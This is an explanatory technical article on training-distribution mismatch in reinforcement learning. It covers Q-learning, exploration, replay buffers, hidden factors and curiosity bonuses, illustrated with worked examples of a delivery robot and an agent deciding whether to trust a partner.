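# Training-distribution mismatch in reinforcement learning from exploration and experience replay

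## How a reinforcement learner collects and reuses experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Unlike a supervised learner, which is given examples assembled beforehand, the agent gathers its own training data. The data therefore depend on how the agent, and the people and programs around it, behave while it is learning. Their behavior may be different once the agent is in use. For example, the agent may no longer take random actions to explore, or it may face opponents unlike those it practised against. The resulting difference between the situations in its training data and those it meets in use is called a training-distribution mismatch. It can leave the agent well trained for situations that rarely come up in use.

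### Agent, environment and partner

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce the problem to three signals passed between an agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action, and the reward is a number from the environment that defines the task. A chess program, for example, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each available action.

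The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it arrives on the next step and counts as 8.1 if it arrives two steps after that. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

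The latest observation often does not fully describe the situation. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The agent can then choose its action using the history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode, or a shortened form of it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a shortened history of the last four frames on the screen to train their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), to play Atari games.

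Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, even a robot's own motors. By that rule, the environment also includes any partner, which here means another agent whose behaviour affects the learner's reward, whether teammate, rival, opponent or user. The most common method for training several learners at once is independent Q-learning. As Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the environment, which therefore changes whenever they do. This requires no extra machinery, but it mixes the effects of the partner's habits into the learner's value estimates without identifying them as the partner's.

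### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, keeps an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and corrects it after each step. It first computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b),$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed the action and $s'$ is the next state. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the action estimated to be best in the next state. The old estimate then moves part of the way towards it:

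$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

Take a delivery robot that has to pass through a doorway people also use. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let every estimate start at 0. On its first run the robot starts at the doorway and goes ahead, a person yields, and the run ends with a reward of 10. The new estimate is

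$$Q(\text{doorway}, \text{go}) = 0 + 0.5\,(10 - 0) = 5.$$

The second run starts one step back, in the corridor. The robot advances, pays a time cost of 1, and reaches the doorway, where its best estimate is now 5:

$$Q(\text{corridor}, \text{advance}) = 0 + 0.5\,(-1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0) = 1.75.$$

The corridor has never produced a positive reward, but its estimate is positive because the update passed back part of the doorway's estimate, which was based on one person giving way. If the next person walks straight on and the robot gets −10, the doorway estimate drops from 5 to −2.5, and later visits to the corridor will lower the corridor's estimate too.

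The step size therefore determines how much of the training history an estimate reflects. Sutton and Barto show that with a constant $\alpha$, the estimate is a weighted average in which the weight of older rewards shrinks exponentially. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest encounter at the doorway gets half the weight and the one before it a quarter. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the last ten encounters together get about 65%. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit weights all encounters equally, which works well if people's behaviour is stable but makes the estimate slow to adjust when it changes.

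A table of estimates works for small problems. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that computes $Q(s,a)$, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. An update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so it matters a good deal which states are updated and how often.

### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward never learns which of its low estimates are wrong. Sutton and Barto ran such a greedy agent on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again.

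The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. Since the random pick can also land on that action, an agent with ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes it 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. On the same problems, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ usually found the best action sooner than $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but it kept trying worse actions more often afterward, so the lower rate would eventually perform better. Practitioners therefore commonly start with a high $\varepsilon$ and lower it during training. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ linearly from 1, where every action is random, to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million.

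The behaviour policy is the rule the agent follows while gathering experience, including its exploration, and the final policy is the rule it follows once training and exploration have ended. A partner who adapts to the agent during training adapts to the behaviour policy, including its random moves.

### Learning about one policy from another

An on-policy method evaluates and improves the policy that generates its data, while an off-policy method learns about a different policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whether or not the agent takes that action.

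A textbook gridworld called the cliff walk illustrates the difference. The agent must get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, but keeps falling off during training because of its random steps. Sarsa, a related on-policy method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more reward during training. The edge path is better once exploration is switched off, and both methods learn it if $\varepsilon$ falls gradually to zero.

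Off-policy learning thus removes the agent's own future random moves from the target. The target still depends on $r$ and $s'$, which come from the environment, including any partners, as it was when the experience was collected.

A more general correction is the importance weight. Suppose samples come from a distribution $q$ but the quantity of interest is an average under another distribution $p$. Multiplying each sample $x$ by

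$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

makes the samples count as if they came from $p$. If people yield to the robot in 60% of training encounters but in 90% of encounters where it will work, each yielding encounter gets a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each of the others 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

In off-policy learning the two distributions are usually policies, and the weight for a single action is its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weight for a whole episode is the product of these weights, which can grow very large. Sutton and Barto give an example with one state and two actions, in which the policy of interest always goes left and the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability. Every left move doubles the weight, so ten in a row give a weight of 1,024. The correct value is 1, but the plain weighted estimate has not settled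 on it after millions of episodes because its variance is infinite. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes fixes this case and usually helps in others, though it adds some bias that fades as data accumulate. No weighting method works if the behaviour policy never takes an action that the policy of interest might take, because there is no sample to reweight. Sutton and Barto call the requirement that this never happens coverage.

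### The replay buffer

Basic Q-learning uses each step of experience once and then discards it. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested experience replay as one of three extensions and found that the extensions sped up learning and in many cases improved final performance. Later authors usually credit Lin (1992), *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, which compared eight frameworks. Two decades later, DQN made experience replay standard, with versions in 2013 and 2015. The 2015 version learned 49 Atari games with a single set of settings.

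The replay buffer stores past steps. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The update also depends on whether the episode ended there, because if it did, the target is the reward alone. The buffer has a fixed size, and in the usual design, described in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), each new record replaces the oldest. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. After every action, their program drew 32 records uniformly at random and updated the network on them.

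One reason to store experience in a replay buffer is to reuse it, which matters when new experience is slow or expensive to collect. If the learner samples a batch of 32 records for every new step, it uses each record in about 32 updates on average before the record drops out, whatever the size of the buffer.

The other reason is stability. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order gets pulled towards whatever happened last. There is also a feedback loop between the agent's preferences and its data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently prefers to move left gets most of its data from the left side of the screen, until its preference switches and the data shift too. Sampling at random from a long stretch of past experience averages over such swings. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that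 DQN's performance deteriorated severely when replay was switched off. Sutton and Barto recount tests on five games in which replay helped, as did computing the targets from a second copy of the network that stayed frozen between periodic refreshes. Using both helped far more than using either alone.

Replay also commits the designer to off-policy learning, since most records in the buffer come from earlier versions of the policy.

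### Self-play, and where the data can drift

In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength and does not need human opponents. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later learned Go from self-play alone.

Its predecessor AlphaGo gave an early hint that such practice can leave out some of the moves people play. DeepMind first trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved a copy of it through self-play. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo did better against human opponents when its search used the original to suggest moves. According to Sutton and Barto, the team guessed that self-play had tuned the improved network to optimal moves rather than the wider range that people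 play. For judging positions, however, the network derived from self-play was better.

Training data can differ from deployment data because of what the agent encounters, what the buffer stores, or what the program samples from the buffer. What the agent encounters depends on its behaviour policy and on what its partners are doing at the time. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, see this as an opportunity, since a learner that can change its own training distribution might also choose a better one.

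Because a replay buffer stores past experience, its contents lag behind the current exploration rate. When Mnih and colleagues' exploration rate reached 0.1, their million-frame buffer still held the entire descent from 1, during which an average of 55% of actions were random. A smaller buffer would have discarded that phase sooner, but Zhang and Sutton (2017) found in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* that a buffer that is too small or too large can badly hurt learning. Uniform sampling reproduces whatever mixture the buffer holds, while other rules, such as the one in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), favour some records.

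## What the mismatch is and when it changes what is learned

A training-distribution mismatch involves three sets of frequencies. The deployment distribution is how often each environment condition and partner behaviour occurs when people use the trained agent. The encountered distribution is how often each occurs while the agent gathers experience. The update distribution is how often the training program uses each piece of experience to update the agent, after any replay, weighting or filtering.

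The delivery robot from the previous section can have three different success rates for going ahead at the same doorway. Going ahead earns it 10 if the person yields and −10 if not, while waiting earns 0. People yield in 90% of encounters in deployment but only 60% in training. The replay program also draws each failed encounter three times as often as each successful one. Out of ten training encounters, the six successes count once each and the four failures three times each, so successes make up 6 of every 18 updates, or one third.

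| Distribution | How often the person yields | Average reward for going |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 90% | 8 |
| Encountered | 60% | 2 |
| Update | 33% | −3.3 |

The robot's estimate settles near −3.3, so it waits at doorways where going would earn it 8 on average. If the program drew successes and failures evenly, the estimate would be about 2, which is still too low, but the robot would go. A mismatch can therefore distort an estimate without changing what the agent does.

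### How often a situation occurs, and what follows

Each record of experience contains a state and action $(s,a)$ and what came of them, a reward and a next state $(r,s')$. Its probability is a product of two factors:

$$P(s,a,r,s') = d(s,a)\; p(r,s' \mid s,a)$$

The factor $d$ is how often the agent takes that action in that state, and $p$ is how likely each outcome is once it does. Training in a building with more narrow doorways changes $d$, provided the robot can see how wide a doorway is. Training among people less willing to yield at a narrow doorway changes $p$.

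A difference in $d$ alone does not change what tabular Q-learning eventually learns. The table has a separate entry for each state and action, and the correct entries satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{r,s'} p(r,s' \mid s,a)\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The frequency $d$ does not appear. If the robot meets narrow doorways ten times as often in training as in deployment, it corrects those entries more often, but it averages over the same mix of outcomes.

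According to the lecture notes *Q-Learning*, this result requires that the agent keep visiting every state-action pair, and that the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets the step-size condition, but a constant one does not. The number of states and actions must also be finite, and the environment must stay the same. Because of this result, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) called Q-learning "exploration insensitive" in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*. Theorists still work in this setting. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses Q-learning from a single stream of experience, generated by a behaviour policy that may be very different from the best one.

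Frequencies do affect how long learning takes. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of $1/n$ and a discount rate near 1, the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\frac{1}{t^{R(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of updates and $R$ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal frequencies, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many updates. If the rarest pair is half as frequent as the commonest, it takes about a million times as many. These are upper bounds, and practical methods use better step sizes, but the dependence on rare pairs is general. In *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy also depends on the least-visited pair. An agent that stops training early can thus have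 poor estimates for situations that were rare in training and are common in deployment.

### Five conditions for lasting harm

More training does not remove the harm if any of the following holds.

1. A hidden factor affects the outcome. The robot cannot see whether a person is in a hurry, so one entry averages over hurried and unhurried people. If it trains only at rush hour, it will wait too often at quiet times.
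2. Sampling depends on outcomes. The replay program draws failures three times as often as successes. Going ahead then appears to earn −3.3 when it earned 2 in training.
3. Experience is stale. Of 500 stored encounters, 400 date from when the robot moved unsteadily and only 30% of people yielded, whereas 90% yield now. The stored rate is 42%, which puts the value of going at −1.6 instead of 8.
4. Coverage is missing. The robot never met an automatic door in training. Its table entries for that door still hold their starting values.
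5. A function approximator has to trade errors in one place against errors in another. Going is worth 8 at wide doorways and −4 at narrow ones, but the model can give only one value for both. If a quarter of the training doorways are wide, that value is −1 and the robot waits at both kinds.

Oversampling is harmful only when it depends on what happened after the action. For example, replaying narrow doorways three times as often as wide ones doesn't bias a table of learned values, because every outcome at a narrow doorway gets the same extra weight. But replaying failures three times as often changes the mix of outcomes used to estimate an entry, which biases the estimate.

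The usual guarantees fail when the training data misses some state-action pairs. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that the general bound on the data Q-learning needs has the frequency of the rarest pair in its denominator, so the bound becomes infinite when that frequency is zero. Such gaps are not always harmful. The same paper notes that data from an expert who never takes clearly bad actions can be more informative than a general sample, even though it leaves those actions out. Gaps are harmful when the missing data is needed in deployment. In a two-dimensional navigation task in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), agents trained on goals spread evenly over all four directions adapted better to new goals than agents trained on a partial or biased selection.

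### Function approximation and the spread of errors

The model that gives both kinds of doorway the same value is too simple to be right about either. A larger network can distinguish them, but the data distribution can still make its estimates wrong. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) traced this problem to the Q-learning target, which includes the network's own estimate for the next state.

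In a one-step task, the target is just the reward. If the agent overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a lower reward than predicted and corrects the estimate. Kumar and colleagues call this corrective feedback. In a longer task, an overestimate at one state may come from a later state that the agent rarely reaches. The agent can then visit the earlier state many times and copy the same error into its estimate each time.

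Their illustration is a tree of seven states: a root, two states below it and four leaves, where the episode ends with a reward. Every episode starts at the root, so the root appears in the data more often than any single leaf. Most updates therefore happen near the top, using leaf values that are still wrong. The approximator also ties the states together in two groups, so that updating one state changes the others in its group, and these updates can spoil values elsewhere that were already right. If the program updates the leaves first and works upward, it learns the correct values in a few rounds.

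A table would eventually learn the correct values even from the uneven data, since each leaf has its own entry. Function approximation does not guarantee this. Kumar and colleagues constructed a family of tasks with $2^H$ states in which the approximator can represent the correct values almost perfectly. Q-learning trained on its own recent data or on a replay buffer may never converge on these tasks, and if it does, the number of full update rounds it needs grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, raising $H$ from 20 to 60 multiplies this minimum by about 68.

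They then tested small tasks whose correct values they could compute. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weights, so missing coverage could not explain the results. When the weights followed the latest policy, the error fell quickly at first but levelled off well above zero. Replay-buffer weights led to poor final solutions less often, but training was unstable, and performance sometimes fell after nearly reaching the optimum. Their remedy, also called DisCor, gives less weight to records whose targets are probably wrong. Adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, made the final success rate 50% higher on a benchmark of ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

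Training on the deployment distribution is therefore not always best when the learner is a network. An agent deployed in the tree would also pass through the root every time and see each leaf only occasionally, which is the same distribution that caused the trouble. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (Robohub, 2020), by the same researchers, describes earlier tests in which sampling all states and actions equally seemed to work best.

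When task frequencies change after a model is trained, the effect on its average error depends on how its errors are distributed across tasks. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) derived this effect for networks that make predictions from a small dataset supplied as input. The change in average error equals the covariance, over the training tasks, between the model's error on a task and the ratio of that task's deployment frequency to its training frequency. For example, if the error is 0.1 on tasks that make up 90% of training and 0.5 on the other 10%, the average is 0.14. If deployment has equal numbers of both, the average rises to 0.30, and the increase of 0.16 is the covariance. If the error were the same on both kinds of task, the shift would not change the average. Their models predict rather than act, but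 the arithmetic applies to any average error. Tasks that training could never produce need a separate term, because no reweighting of the training data can represent them.

### When a hidden factor changes the best action

Many factors are hidden only temporarily, so it matters what the agent knows when it acts. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) derived the condition for curricula, which are training schemes that choose the environments an agent practises in, in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, a self-driving car gets extra practice on icy roads because ice is difficult. The car usually cannot see ice in advance, so it may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather. The derivation does not depend on what shifted the frequencies, so it also applies to exploration and replay.

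Let $\theta$ be the value of the hidden factor, here icy or dry, and let $\tau_t$ be the agent's history up to time $t$. The value of following policy $\pi$ from that point in deployment is

$$\overline{V}(\pi \mid \tau_t) = \sum_\theta \overline{P}(\theta \mid \tau_t)\,\tilde{V}(\pi \mid \tau_t,\theta) \;\propto\; \sum_\theta \overline{P}(\theta)\,\tilde{P}(\tau_t \mid \theta)\,\tilde{V}(\pi \mid \tau_t,\theta).$$

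A bar marks quantities that depend on the deployment distribution. $\overline{P}(\theta)$ is how common each value of the factor is in deployment, and $\overline{P}(\theta \mid \tau_t)$ is how probable that value is given the history. A tilde marks quantities that do not depend on how common $\theta$ is. $\tilde{P}(\tau_t \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the history if $\theta$ is the true value, and $\tilde{V}(\pi \mid \tau_t,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from then on in that case. The two sides are proportional ($\propto$) because the right-hand side is not divided by the total probability of the history. That probability is the same for every policy under comparison, so it does not affect which is best.

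Training replaces $\overline{P}(\theta)$ with the training frequency $P(\theta)$ and changes nothing else. Suppose the history is possible under only one value, $\theta^*$. Every other term in the sum is then zero. After the division, the remaining term has a weight of exactly 1, however common $\theta^*$ is, as long as it sometimes occurs in both training and deployment. The value is therefore $\tilde{V}(\pi \mid \tau_t,\theta^*)$ in both, so the same policy is best. Jiang and colleagues write that the history's probability under $\theta^*$ must be 1, but it only has to be above zero there and zero under every other value.

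So, given coverage, a shift in the factor's frequency can change the best action at a history only if the history does not determine the factor's value. Even then, the factor may not affect the reward, or the same action may be best under both sets of frequencies.

Discovering the hidden factor later does not help with earlier decisions. A car may detect ice when it skids, but by then it has already chosen its speed. A longer memory helps when past observations contain information about the hidden state. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) covers agents that act on their last few observations and actions. What they learn depends on how often each hidden state occurs under the exploration policy, but, under suitable conditions, the bound on the resulting loss shrinks exponentially as the memory gets longer. Jiang and colleagues' correction, SAMPLR, keeps the curriculum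 but computes its updates as if each value of the hidden factor occurred as often as it does in deployment.

### An example: whether to trust a partner

Suppose an agent meets partners who are either reliable or exploitative, and it cannot tell which. Trusting a reliable partner pays 2, trusting an exploitative one pays −4, and abstaining pays 0. If a fraction $p$ of partners are reliable, trusting pays on average

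$$2p - 4(1-p) = 6p - 4,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 2/3.

In training, only 50% of partners are reliable, and the agent learns that trusting yields an average reward of −1. In deployment, 90% are reliable and trusting would yield 1.4 on average, but the agent abstains and forgoes that reward. More training with the same mix of partners would only make the estimate of −1 more precise.

Now the agent gets a clue before it decides. A good clue is three times as likely from a reliable partner as from an exploitative one (75% against 25%), and a bad clue is a third as likely (25% against 75%). These factors, 3 and 1/3, are called likelihood ratios. To get the odds that a partner is reliable after the clue, the agent multiplies the odds before it by the likelihood ratio. Trusting is right when the new odds exceed 2 to 1.

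| Clue | Odds in training | Trusting pays in training | Odds in deployment | Trusting pays in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Good | 3 | 0.5 | 27 | 1.8 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The agent trusts after a good clue, which is also the right choice in deployment. It errs only after a bad clue, when it abstains even though trusting would yield 0.5. Bad clues occur in 30% of deployment encounters, so the agent loses 0.15 per encounter on average, about a ninth of what it loses without clues.

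The training frequencies lead to the wrong choice when the combined likelihood ratio of the clues is between 2/9 and 2. Above 2, trusting is right in both settings, and below 2/9, abstaining is right in both. Two independent bad clues have a combined ratio of 1/9, so the agent is right to abstain after seeing them. In the derivation above, the clue settled the partner's type completely, but the mismatch is also harmless with weaker evidence if the ratio falls outside this range.

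The agent can also find out by trusting. Suppose it meets the same partner $N$ times, remembers what happened, and weights all rewards equally. Trusting once reveals the partner's type, and from then on the agent can trust a reliable partner and avoid an exploitative one. With the training frequencies, this plan pays

$$-1 + (N-1)\times 0.5 \times 2 = N - 2.$$

With three or more encounters, this is better than never trusting. An agent that has learned the best policy for training then starts by trusting, which is also the best policy in deployment, so the mismatch doesn't hurt its performance.

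Short interactions are thus where wrong frequencies do most of their damage. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. They studied Thompson sampling, a method that draws a guess at the truth from the agent's current probabilities and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. Over $H$ decisions, starting from the wrong probabilities changes the expected total reward by at most

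$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B,$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two starting points give to any event, and $B$ is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions. For one encounter in the trust example, TV is 0.4 and $B$ is 4, so the bound is 3.2. The actual loss is 0.56, because a Thompson sampler that starts at 50% trusts half the time instead of 90% of the time. Their worst-case examples show that the $H^2$ cannot be improved in general. With very many decisions, however, the agent eventually learns to act well as long as its starting probabilities gave the truth some small weight.

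### In what sense an agent believes anything about deployment

Whether the agent in the example literally believes that half of its future partners will be reliable depends on the kind of agent. A Thompson sampler does, because it stores a probability for each type of partner, and a programmer who learns the deployment rate can change the probability for reliable partners from 0.5 to 0.9.

A Q-learner stores only value estimates. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved what these estimates converge to when the agent cannot see the full state $s$ and acts on a summary $z$ of its history. Their version of Q-learning includes a term that keeps the learned policy partly random, and it uses a fixed behaviour policy $\mu$ that keeps trying every action after every summary. The table converges to the solution of a simpler problem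 with the rewards

$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\,\zeta_\mu(s \mid z),$$

where $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is how often the hidden state is $s$ when the summary is $z$, in the long run under $\mu$. The chances of moving from one summary to the next are averaged in the same way. In the trust example without clues, the formula gives $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-4) = -1$. The training frequencies appear where a Bayesian calculation would put a prior, the probability assigned to each possibility before any evidence comes in.

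One can object that a value table contains no beliefs. It contains −1, not 0.5. It would also contain −1 if 90% of partners were reliable and each of the others gave the agent a reward of −28, so nothing in the table distinguishes the two cases.

The objection is right that the table does not store the frequency of reliable partners separately, but the agent still acts as if it had a prior. With payoffs of 2 and −4, trusting after a good clue and abstaining after a bad one is the best policy for someone who thinks that between 40% and about 86% of partners are reliable, but not for someone who knows the figure is 90%. "Belief" is shorthand for this pattern of choices, and the agent need not represent deployment in any way. Because the frequency is not stored separately, nobody can correct it by changing one number. The agent needs new experience or a reweighting of the old.

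The pattern is clearest in meta-training, where agents with memory train on many related tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two options with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and drew new task settings from a fixed distribution. The networks behaved almost identically to exact Bayesian solutions that used this distribution as their prior. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into the running totals that the exact solutions keep. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks also kept irrelevant details such as the order of coin tosses.

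Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks simple enough to have exact solutions, and the network's match to those solutions depends on its being able to represent the best policy and on training finding it. Hülskamp and colleagues found that their larger networks also generally recovered the Bayesian answer very well in prediction, with the remaining errors mainly in cases that were rare in training. None of these networks has to carry out Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trained model as approximating the mapping from evidence to prediction that Bayes' rule would give under the training distribution.

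In such networks the prior is as hard to change as it is in a value table. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, describe it as "baked into model weights", so changing it normally takes more training. They instead train a network on many different priors and show it example datasets from the relevant prior before each new task. On simple regression problems, changing the examples changed the predictions much as changing the prior would. Without something like this, even a perfectly trained agent has no reason to become more cautious when the frequencies change. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities.

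## Curiosity and the behaviours it over-represents

Random actions are enough for exploration when a few lucky moves can earn a reward, but they work badly when the reward is hundreds of steps away. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room maze from the video game Doom in which the best route to the goal took about 270 steps. An agent that explored at random never learned to reach the goal.

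The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward in training for reaching what is new or hard to predict:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{task reward} + \beta \times \text{bonus}$$

The designer chooses the weight $\beta$. In deployment only the task reward matters.

The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting visits fails when the state is a camera image, because the same image almost never comes up twice. Researchers therefore estimate novelty with neural networks.

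A "curious" agent, which receives an exploration bonus, is designed to change the distribution of data it encounters. It collects more data where the bonus is high, and where that is depends on how the designer computes the bonus.

### Three ways to compute the bonus

**Prediction error.** Pathak and colleagues' agent learns a forward model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. At each step, one network turns the current screen into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$. The forward model takes these features and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

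$$\text{bonus}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

The model then trains on the step, so similar steps earn a smaller bonus next time. The agent therefore seeks out events the model cannot yet predict.

With this bonus the agent solved the maze in every run. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, with no task reward, it crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. The researchers suggest it learned this because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. When they moved the trained agent to the third level, it got stuck at a hard passage. It already knew everything before that point, so the bonus dropped almost to zero and its play got worse. The researchers compare this decline to boredom.

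**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the forward model with an artificial prediction task. They set up a target network $f$ with random weights that never change, and trained a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on the observations the agent collects. For an observation $x$, the bonus is

$$\text{bonus}(x) = \left\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

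The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the agent encounters similar ones. The agent therefore seeks rare observations, whether or not it can predict what comes next.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Their bonus avoids the second and third because its target is a fixed function of the observation that the second network can represent. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, their agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a forward-model bonus. An average human scores 4,753.

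**Learning progress.** The third kind of bonus pays for improvement in the model's predictions. An old and a new version of the model predict the same event, and the bonus is the old version's error minus the new version's:

$$\text{bonus} = L(\theta_{\text{old}}) - L(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights and $L$ is its prediction error. The agent seeks events that it is currently learning to predict. The bonus fades once the model predicts an event well, and stays near zero for events the model cannot learn to predict.

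The idea dates from 1991, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found a cheap one. Instead of storing many past models, they keep a single old model and move it slightly towards the new one after each update:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.0005\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

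### The noisy television and the erratic partner

A well-known flaw of using prediction error as a bonus is that it rewards the agent for watching random noise. If a television in the agent's world shows static, the agent can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps watching. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although agents that trained long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal reliably.

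The problem also occurred without a television in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent with the forward-model bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary the model could not predict which room the next step would end in.

An erratic partner can have the same effect. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two corridors during training. People yield 90% of the time in the north corridor and 40% of the time in the south, with no pattern the robot could learn. Going ahead earns a reward of 10 or −10, as before. Let the bonus for each outcome be $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. Even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability.

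| Corridor | Average task reward | Average bonus | Training reward at $\beta = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 0.47 | 22.1 |
| South | −2 | 0.97 | 27.1 |

When the weight $\beta$ is above about 20, the robot prefers the corridor where it does worse, and more training does not change this. If the task rewards were 1 and −1, the threshold would be about 2, so a weight that is safe in one task can be far too large in another.

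The partner does not have to be random. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or missing information has the same effect as randomness. For example, a robot that cannot tell who is in a hurry will have trouble predicting even people who behave consistently.

One defence is to choose features that leave out irrelevant noise. Pathak and colleagues trained their feature network to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken. Leaves moving in the wind do not help predict the action, so training does not push the network to represent them. When the researchers filled 40% of the screen with static, the agent still solved the maze, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

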